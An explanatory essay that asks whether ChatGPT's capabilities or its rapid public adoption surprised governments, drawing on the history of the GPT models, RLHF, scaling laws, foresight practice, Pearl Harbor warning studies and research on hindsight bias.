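# Whether ChatGPT surprised governments by its capabilities or by its adoption

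## ChatGPT and the government units that look ahead

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022. Tens of millions of people were using it within about three months, and officials in several countries began revising AI policies they had only recently written. Many governments employ people to watch for developments of this kind, and opinions differ on what those people missed.

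Some observers say nobody in government saw the technology coming, usually citing the European Union. In April 2021 the EU's executive proposed the AI Act, a law that regulates AI according to how people use it. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's head of digital policy, called it "future-proof". A December 2023 report in the Deccan Herald said ChatGPT "blindsided" EU policymakers, whose draft did not mention the type of AI behind the chatbot. The news agency AP also said they were "caught off guard". Officials in Canberra scrambled to respond too, according to Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government*, which draws on emails the outlet obtained under freedom-of-information law.

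Others argue that the technology had been publicly known for years and that only the public's response was new. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, tweeted in January 2023 that press and public were wrong to see ChatGPT as a "unique technological breakthrough". Fortune (2023) reported that AI researchers generally agreed with the substance of this. Uuk (2026) makes a similar case about Brussels in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk writes that several groups warned in an August 2021 consultation that the draft law had no answer to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can use for many different tasks, and that ChatGPT only made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that gave the warning, and so has an interest in crediting it with foresight, but the consultation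 did take place more than a year before ChatGPT's launch.

Jack Clark's experience in Washington supports the same conclusion. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had for years given AI tutorials for lawmakers that usually drew a few congressional aides. The Deccan Herald reported that the sessions filled up after ChatGPT became popular.

Whether ChatGPT's capabilities or its adoption surprised a government affects what expertise that government needs. One that failed to see what the software could do needs staff who read machine-learning papers, while one that read the papers but misjudged the public needs people who understand how consumer products spread and how a subject becomes front-page news. It's also quite possible that a ministry made one of these mistakes and the same country's parliament made the other.

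### What a language model is

The software behind ChatGPT is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow, with "Paris" near the top. To write a paragraph, the program picks one of the likely words or fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers pretrain such a program by having it guess each next word in a very large body of text. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes pretraining the company's model GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes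 of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the team followed links that users of the forum site Reddit had posted and other users had rated well.

Guessing words can produce something useful because, according to OpenAI, a varied enough slice of the web contains many demonstrations of tasks. For example, a phrase may appear next to its translation, or a question just before its answer. A program that predicts such passages well can, to some degree, do the tasks.

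OpenAI then repeated the recipe at a larger scale and added further training on top. The series ran like this:

- GPT-2, February 2019: 1.5 billion parameters, and able to write coherent paragraphs.
- GPT-3, May 2020: 175 billion parameters, and able to pick up a new task from a few examples.
- InstructGPT, January 2022: GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, so that it follows instructions.
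- GPT-3.5, early 2022: an updated version of GPT-3, in a series of several models.
- ChatGPT, 30 November 2022: a GPT-3.5 model with further training for conversation.

GPT-3 differed from earlier models in how people used it as well as in its size. Earlier systems generally had to be retrained on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes putting examples in the prompt instead, which is the text a user gives the model to continue. Someone who wants a translation types several English sentences, each with its French version, then a new English sentence, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. OpenAI offered the model to customers through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and get text back. A determined outsider could therefore try GPT-3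 long before ChatGPT existed, though writing a prompt that worked took some skill.

### Training on human feedback

The skill was necessary because a pretrained model simply continues the text it is given, even when that text is a request. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar lines about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, since on a random web page such a request could well be part of a list. InstructGPT returned a sentence about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

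Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out how OpenAI got from one to the other. The company hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts, some from users of the API and some that the contractors made up.
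2. The model produced several answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, and contractors ranked the answers. From the rankings the team trained a separate program, the reward model, which takes an answer and returns a number estimating how much a contractor would like it.
3. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

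Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had helpful examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the first group wasn't simply recognising its own taste.

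In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests did not differ much from those of earlier models, but that ordinary people found it easier to use. This complicates the dispute because it blurs what counts as a new capability. An official who had followed the test scores would have found little new in ChatGPT, but one who had asked GPT-3 a plain question in 2020, received unrelated text about the Big Bang and given up would have found a great deal.

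### The launch

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as "a sibling model to InstructGPT" that differed mainly in its training data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the team mixed these with InstructGPT data recast as dialogue. The ranking and reinforcement steps were the same as for InstructGPT. ChatGPT was free to use during a "research preview", which OpenAI said was meant to help it learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers, could change its reply when a question was slightly reworded, and was wordy. OpenAI also ran a contest for useful feedback, with up to $500 in API credits as a prize. VentureBeat called ChatGPT "an early demo" on the day of the launch.

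Expectations inside the company matched the modest label. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", and Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. People who look back on a success may tidy up their memories of it. Here, though, the announcement from the day itself bears them out, since it describes the same methods as for InstructGPT with slight differences in how the team collected data. (The model names are looser than the chronology. Heaven calls InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5, while Ouyang and colleagues give GPT-3 as the model they tuned.)

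The habits of existing customers did not clearly point to a chatbot either. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts sent to OpenAI's models, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 8.4% were chat. The prompts came mostly from people experimenting in the company's test interface, who may not have resembled the general public. But an analyst looking for public evidence of demand in the spring of 2022 would have found these figures, which did not suggest that a chat window would soon matter so much.

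### What foresight units do

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it said governments should do more to monitor the "societal impact and diffusion of AI technologies" and to measure how the capabilities of such systems were progressing. People now argue about the same two things, diffusion and capability, and several governments already had bodies with a brief wide enough to cover both.

A foresight unit is a government or parliamentary body that studies possible futures and reports on them to decision-makers. The UK's Government Office for Science has used case studies of eight countries that build such work into policy-making: Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The bodies that do this work vary considerably, especially in whom they serve.

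- The US National Intelligence Council is a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence. From 1997 it published *Global Trends*, a public report looking roughly two decades ahead, about once in each presidential term.
- Policy Horizons Canada sits within the federal civil service and writes for other departments. It produced the Government of Canada's *The future of generative AI* (2023) six months after ChatGPT's launch.
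- Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, whose members are sitting politicians. Once in each electoral term the government submits a report on the future, and the committee replies to it.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has foresight staff who advise its leadership and its member countries.

The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint paper with the OECD, describes foresight as exploring "multiple plausible futures" and helping governments and other organisations prepare for them. The people in these units are therefore not quite making predictions in the ordinary sense.

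Much of the raw material comes from horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Analysts read scientific papers, patents, the trade press and company announcements, and log anything unexpected. They group the entries and ask specialists which groups to examine further. The result may be a short note to a department or a chapter in a longer report.

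The scanners hope to catch weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a possible change. The term comes from Igor Ansoff, a management scholar who published "Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals" in 1975. Ansoff had in mind the recent oil crisis, which surprised large Western firms even though forecasts of it were public. Some of the surprised managers had those forecasts on their desks. Ansoff blamed planning systems that could only use precise information. A firm that waits until it can calculate the effect of a threat may have no time left to respond, so he advised firms to respond in stages. They would watch more closely while the sign was vague, keep their options open as it became clearer, and commit serious money only when the threat was well defined.

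GPT-2 fits the description well. It could write a reasonable page of text on a familiar topic such as Brexit about half the time, but other samples described fires burning under water. A horizon scanner in 2019 could defensibly have logged it as a curiosity or as the start of something important, though the choice looks easier in hindsight. The same scan would also have turned up driverless cars, facial recognition and faked video, all of which deserved more attention from policymakers at the time.

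A wild card is an event that analysts judge improbable but that would have large effects if it happened, such as a solar storm that knocks out power grids across a continent. Unlike "weak signal", the term includes a judgement about likelihood. So if an old foresight report lists conversational AI as a wild card, its writers had imagined the technology but thought it unlikely.

Longer foresight reports often build scenarios, a handful of coherent stories about how the future might go. The UK government, for instance, has presented five "plausible scenarios" for AI in 2030 to help policymakers develop proposals that hold up under uncertainty. Scenario reports usually leave out probabilities, because a minister who reads that one story has a 60% chance may plan for that story and neglect the rest. Without the number, the minister has to consider how a policy would fare in each. But leaving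 out probabilities also means that nobody can score the report's accuracy afterwards. If a forecaster gives many events a 5% chance, such as a mass-market chatbot arriving by the end of 2022, others can check whether about one in twenty of them happens. A scenario in which citizens talk to AI assistants every day can't be checked this way, because it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

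## What it means for a government to be surprised

In one sense, surprise depends on the probability a person gave to an event before it happened. A forecaster who gave a mass-market chatbot a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2022 had reason to be surprised when ChatGPT came out, while one who gave it a 60% chance did not.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. In one example, someone expects a warm morning and opens the curtains on a street covered in snow. That person may feel surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because they now have to trust the weather forecast less. Some definitions therefore measure how unlikely an observation seemed, and others measure how much it changes the observer's beliefs. The dispute over ChatGPT is about what governments expected beforehand, so the definitions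 based on unlikeliness are the relevant ones.

An observer could have misjudged three separate things:

- Capability surprise means that the observer had given a low probability to AI systems being able to do what they turned out to do by a given date.
- Adoption surprise means that the observer had given a low probability to the speed or scale of public use, given that the capability existed.
- Salience surprise means that the observer had given a low probability to the subject becoming a leading political issue so soon, given the capability and its use.

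The word "given" prevents one mistake from being counted twice. An official who thought in 2021 that fluent chatbots were 20 years away would also have denied that millions of people would be using one in early 2023. That denial follows from the mistake about the technology, so it isn't evidence of how the official thought the public would respond to such a chatbot. To learn that, someone would have had to show the official a working ChatGPT and ask how many people would use it if it went on the web the next month.

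ChatGPT's ease of use is a borderline case between capability and adoption, but it makes sense to treat it as a capability because contractors could measure the improvement. OpenAI's decision to let anyone use the chatbot for free belongs with adoption.

### Measuring surprise in bits

If an observer gave an event probability p, their surprise when it happens is log2(1/p) bits. An event they thought as likely as heads on a coin toss carries 1 bit of surprise. Each halving of the probability adds another bit, so a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this quantity Shannon surprise and trace it to information theory.

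For ChatGPT, the probability of the whole course of events is a product:

P(all three) = P(capability) × P(uptake given capability) × P(political reaction given both)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The total surprise is therefore the surprise at the capability, plus the surprise at the uptake, plus the surprise at the reaction, and one can see how much each contributed. The two officials in this table are invented:

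| | Official A: probability | Official A: surprise | Official B: probability | Official B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by the end of 2022 | 0.3 | 1.7 bits | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| Rapid uptake, given the capability | 0.02 | 5.6 bits | 0.3 | 1.7 bits |
| Political reaction, given both | 0.5 | 1.0 bit | 0.5 | 1.0 bit |
| All three | 0.003 | 8.4 bits | 0.003 | 8.4 bits |

(The parts add up to 8.4 before rounding.) Both officials gave the whole sequence a 3 in 1,000 chance, and in January 2023 both would truthfully have said they were astonished. But A had judged the technology fairly well and misjudged the public, while B had done the opposite. No one could tell from their astonishment alone which mistake each had made.

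It may also be that no single step accounts for most of the surprise. An official who gave each of the three steps a probability of 0.2 would have given the whole sequence a probability below 1%. That amounts to about 7 bits of surprise, with 2.3 bits from each step.

How surprising each event looks depends on how narrowly it is described. If "capability" means writing a coherent paragraph and "adoption" means reaching a particular number of users by a particular week, adoption will look like the bigger surprise whatever officials believed, because precise events are less probable than vague ones. A fair comparison needs descriptions that are about equally specific. Officials seldom wrote down probabilities, so the evidence will usually support only a rough ranking, such as "they thought the technology likely and mass use unlikely".

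### Whether and when

People can be right that something will happen and wrong about the date. These errors can be measured separately, because the probability of an event by the end of 2022 is the probability that it ever happens multiplied by the probability that it happens by then if it happens at all. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that chatbots like ChatGPT would eventually exist, but thought there was only a 5% chance that they would come by the end of 2022 if they came at all. The analyst's surprise would be about 0.2 bits that such chatbots exist and 4.3 bits that they came so early.

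This analyst was wrong only about how soon such chatbots would arrive, while a colleague who thought them impossible had misunderstood the technology. A policymaker could have acted on the analyst's view, for instance by putting a review clause in a law. All three kinds of surprise include timing, so an observer who expected ChatGPT in 2035 still counts as surprised by its capabilities in 2022.

Few officials give both a date and a probability. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) reconstruct what such a forecast might have looked like before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. For each of six possible targets, they estimate the probability that the Japanese carriers would arrive within range by any given half-day. An admiral could have seen from these estimates that an attack on Manila within 30 days had a probability of 0.85, and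 used that to decide whether to wait for reinforcements that would take about that long. A foresight report on AI that gave dates and probabilities would have let a minister make similar decisions.

### Whose surprise it is

The p in the formula is one observer's belief, and a government contains many observers. An analyst in a foresight unit may have tried GPT-3 in 2020. The minister may never have heard of it, and a regulator may have known about it but assumed it was somebody else's responsibility. Whether ChatGPT surprised a government therefore depends on which office or person is meant.

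In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of the warnings before the attack, the economist Thomas Schelling calls surprise in a government "a complicated, diffuse, bureaucratic thing" (extracted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He says it can include intelligence too sensitive to pass to the people who need it, an alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it, and dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling. The last seems the most relevant to chatbots, because software that writes school essays, computer code and legal letters doesn't obviously belong to any one ministry.

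Blum and Paté-Cornell ran into this difficulty when they built their model, which assumes a single decision-maker with a single set of preferences. In 1941 the US Army and Navy had separate chiefs, and Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that treating the two as one person violates this assumption.

### Warning and response

Pearl Harbor is the standard case of a government that had warnings and was still surprised. Schelling's summary was "We just expected wrong." American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, the Navy Department sent its commanders a message explicitly labeled a war warning, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*. It told them to expect an aggressive move within days, probably against the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The timing was about right, but the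 list did not include Hawaii.

Wohlstetter explained the failure in terms of signals and noise. A signal is evidence of what an adversary will do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. After the attack people remembered the signals and forgot the noise, which made the warnings look much clearer than they had been. In a later paper that SKMurphy also quotes, she wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". Evidence will usually be ambiguous, so a government needs a range of responses it can use before it is certain. A decade later, Igor Ansoff gave firms much the same advice about weak signals.

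In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) puts more of the responsibility on leaders, who in his view often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. They can have understandable reasons, such as an earlier false alarm. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the war came. The May alarm proved false, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, found afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. An adviser who had told ministers in 2016 that driverless taxis would be everywhere by 2020 might have had similar trouble persuading them to take GPT-3 seriously.

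Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins are less forgiving. Their 2004 book is about "predictable surprises". *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman 2006) defines a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. One of its examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, that hijackers had tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile in 1994, and that airport screening was poor. Bazerman accepts that nobody knew terrorists would use four planes to attack New York and Washington, but argues that the government knew enough to fix airline security. He attributes such failures to cognitive, organisational and political causes.

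Wohlstetter's account gives a reason to be careful with this argument, because Bazerman lists the clues that pointed to the attack and leaves out the noise. It is easy to speak of "all the information necessary" once one knows which information that was. In *Missed opportunities* (2014), the Harvard Gazette asked Bazerman in effect whether leaders fail to notice or notice and fail to act, and he said the answer is often "somewhere in the middle".

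An article by Watkins and Bazerman, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*, divides the work of avoiding surprises into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. A ministry could fail to recognise that language models mattered. It could recognise this but still rank them below facial recognition. Or it could rank them first but lack the staff or votes to act, in which case it would be unprepared but not surprised.

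ChatGPT differs from the military cases in how much was concealed. Japan hid its fleet, whereas OpenAI published papers about its models and sold access to them, so a government that missed the capability can't blame concealment. Adoption wasn't a secret that governments could have uncovered, because OpenAI didn't foresee it either. The Japanese navy knew where its carriers were going, but OpenAI's own staff expected a modest research release, so inside information about their plans would not have revealed a mass-market success.

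Being unprepared for an event also doesn't prove that an official thought it improbable. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5% on 6 December. Yet an alert was already the better choice in the model on 2 December, when the chance was smaller still, because they had rated an attack without warning as 100,000 times worse than an alert. They based that ratio on their "sense of history", so the result doesn't establish that the Navy should have raised the alarm that day, but it does illustrate how the right response depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A ministry with no plan for chatbots may have thought them very unlikely, or quite likely but not worth planning for.

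### Hindsight bias

Most people who now describe what governments should have known already know what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much difference this makes. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to that work, that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced it.

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage described the terrain, the forces and the early fighting, but not the result. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended, but each got a different ending, so most of them read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact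 in it was.

In the Gurkha example, English-speaking students in Jerusalem who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. That increase cuts the apparent surprise of a British victory from about 1.6 bits to 0.8. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read an ending thought it more probable than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

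The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for students given no ending and 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Trying to disregard the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of others who hadn't known it, which is roughly what a critic does when judging an official. The gap was 8.7 points.

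Knowing the outcome seems to affect memory too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

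Attempts to replicate the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants, while the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues (2025). The size of the effect is uncertain, so subtracting 10 points from everyone's recollections would be a mistake. But the effect suggests an easy precaution, which is to prefer what people wrote before 30 November 2022 to what they said later.

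If hindsight bias is at work, a former official who now says that GPT-3 made everything obvious may be sincere but mistaken. Admissions of surprise run against the bias, so they deserve a little more trust, although "nobody could have known" is also a convenient excuse for an unprepared official. Historians of AI face the same problem, because GPT-3 stands out in the research of 2020 to anyone who knows what it led to. They can correct for this by looking at what else was competing for attention at the time.

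### What would count as evidence

The useful documents are mostly dated ones from before the launch. They bear on the different explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability surprise | Forecasts that put fluent, general-purpose text systems many years away | Accurate accounts of GPT-3, or forecasts of something like ChatGPT by the early 2020s |
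| Adoption surprise | Papers that accept the capability but expect slow uptake, or use mainly by specialists | Estimates of rapid use by the general public, or plans for it |
| Salience surprise | Papers that expect wide use but treat regulation as a routine matter for later | Predictions that wide use would soon push AI up the political agenda |
| A warning without a response | Proof that a warning reached someone with the power to act, who then did nothing | Records showing that the warning never left the unit that wrote it, or that officials acted on it |

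Some of the most vivid evidence does little to distinguish these explanations. The emails from Canberra that Capital Brief obtained show officials hurrying to respond, but officials without a ready plan would hurry under any of them. The EU consultation of August 2021 is more informative because it proves that officials in Brussels received a warning about general-purpose AI, though it doesn't show how likely they thought the danger was.

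A foresight report that doesn't mention language models is the hardest case. Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with a similar case, in which American listening stations picked up no radio signals from the Japanese carriers after 26 November 1941. Analysts reported "No indications of any movement any Fleet units", which a reader could take to mean that the carriers were still at home, though the analysts may have meant only that they didn't know. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate that, with a working listening station, radio silence had a probability of 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters and 0.5 if they were near Oahu. Silence was therefore evidence for home waters, but only by a ratio of 8 to 5. If neither station was working, silence was equally likely wherever the ships were, so it was no evidence of their location.

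The same reasoning applies to reports that don't mention chatbots. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a detailed report on the next decade of AI, authors who thought chatbots unlikely would omit them 90% of the time, and authors who expected them would do so 30% of the time. An omission is then three times as likely from authors who thought chatbots unlikely, which makes it evidence of capability surprise. In a report on water supplies, the figures might be 99% and 97%, so an omission would be almost no evidence of surprise.

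When even a report on AI omits GPT-3, readers can't tell whether its authors had never heard of it, had tried it and been unimpressed, or had cut a paragraph to save space. The omission is even weaker evidence of what they expected about adoption, because authors who left out the technology had no reason to estimate how many people would use it. Ten reports with the same gap may be little better evidence than one if their authors consulted the same experts. Published reports also leave out whatever their authors told ministers in private.

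## What published research showed from 2019 to 2021

Officials could have read about modern language models in ordinary newspapers as early as February 2019. On 14 February, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a fictional story generated by the model, in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile. The next day, the Independent in London published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and the Star in Malaysia published *The AI that can write a fake news story* (2019). BusinessLive in South Africa followed a day later with *AI is getting good at fake news* (2019).

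Press coverage of GPT-2 was mostly about disinformation. OpenAI had encouraged this by withholding the full model for fear of misuse. But its announcement also listed possible uses for such models, including writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents". Anyone who knew GPT-2 only from the press would probably have associated it with faked video and Russian trolls, and would have had little reason to think about homework or office work.

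Experts disagreed from the first day about the danger. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for propaganda if it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years". Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, thought general systems like GPT-2 were the future of the field but wasn't very worried about fake news, because people can easily write it themselves.

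### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The company called this a staged release and intended it to let outsiders study each version before the next one came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience.

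Several universities tested GPT-2 in the meantime. In a Cornell test described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the test measured what a human and the program could do together. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

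Critics doubted that holding the model back had achieved much. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had dismissed the decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

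When the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". An official who had taken the February headlines seriously could reasonably have decided by the end of 2019 that they were a false alarm, and paid less attention to the next warning. In 2020, Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in the operations of state-backed groups since GPT-2's release.

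By August 2019, developers had also found a few other uses for GPT-2. A programmer called Adam King had put up a website where anyone could type a prompt and see the model continue it. Hugging Face had built a conversational demo with the model, and another developer had used it to complete computer code. These were early, crude versions of products that later had very large numbers of users. OpenAI listed all three in the timeline of its August update, where anyone who read past the passages on disinformation could easily find them.

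### Scaling laws

In January 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI published a paper that got much less attention outside the field than GPT-2 had, and that was arguably more informative. It was about scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a fragment of a word.)

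They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average of ln(1/p) over a long text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This is the same formula as for an official's surprise in bits, but with the natural logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6.

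Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. For the number of parameters N, the curve was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Similar formulas held for data and computation. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which lowers it by about 16%.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Change in loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 16% lower | Ample data, and training until the model has nearly stopped improving |
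| Training data | 0.095 | about 20% lower | A large model, with training stopped before it starts to memorise |
| Computation | 0.050 | about 11% lower | Ample data and the best choice of model size |

Making a model larger brings diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% whether the model starts with a million or a billion, but doubling the larger model means adding a thousand times as many parameters. Still, Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this trend weakening at the largest sizes they tried, and they expected larger models to do better.

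A reader could have used this formula to estimate the effect of going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 before GPT-3 existed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Since 117^−0.076 is 0.70, the loss should fall by about 30%, from 2.3 to 1.6. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would then roughly double, from about 10% to about 20%. That is a large improvement because the model has to get hundreds of tokens in a row right to write a page.

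The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The curve continues to hold for models 100 times larger than any in the study.
- The new model has as much training data as it can use, and trains until it has nearly stopped improving.
- The text used for testing resembles the web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used.

All three assumptions could fail to some extent. The second did not hold exactly, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than is ideal for a model of that size. This assumption doesn't matter much, though. Kaplan and colleagues have a combined formula that allows for limited data, and it gives a fall in loss of about 27% between a GPT-2-sized model trained on their 23 billion tokens and a GPT-3-sized one trained on 300 billion.

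The choice of text matters more. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. Its score converts to a loss of 3.02, which is 16% lower than GPT-2's 3.58. The simple formula gives a fall about twice as large. This may be partly because unfamiliar text adds a roughly constant amount to a model's loss, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, so the same improvement is a smaller percentage of the total. On text like its training data, GPT-3 departed only slightly from the expected curve across another hundredfold increase in computation.

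The paper also advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models about five times larger but use only about twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this conclusion led to the development of large models such as GPT-3. The paper indicated that bigger models would predict text better, which gave well-funded laboratories a reason to build them.

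"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave reasons for caution. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the curves existed, and called some of them "especially mysterious". They calculated that their formulas must break down at around a trillion parameters, though they thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They described that point as "many orders of magnitude away", but four months later GPT-3 was within a factor of six of it in parameters. They also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, so even a reader who correctly predicted the 30% fall in loss would not have known what new abilities would come with it.

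Any government could download the paper for free, but it was technical, full of exponents, and had no fake news story to put in a headline. To recognize its importance, a ministry would have needed someone on its staff who read machine-learning papers and could explain to a minister why a few straight lines on a graph were worth attention.

### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. To see how abilities changed with size, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave them dozens of tests. The largest model usually did best, and it gained the most from examples in its prompt.

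GPT-3 answered 71.2% of trivia questions correctly after seeing examples in its prompt. It could not look anything up, yet it beat a system that searched 21 million documents. It scored 65.2% on a set of multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while the average applicant had scored 57%. The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 could use made-up words. After reading that to "screeg" something means to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

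Some researchers had argued that making models larger was "not the path forward", because doubling the size of the largest had recently added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 raised the record on that test from 68% to 76% without examples of the task, and to 86% with them.

The test most relevant to governments was whether people could tell machine-written news from real news. The researchers gave models of different sizes the headlines and subheadings of 25 real articles, along with three other news articles as a guide, and had them write the text. For each model, around 80 people in the United States then judged whether articles of about 200 words came from a human or a machine. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

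| Who wrote the machine articles | How often people judged correctly |
|---|---|
| A deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 62% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) | 52% |

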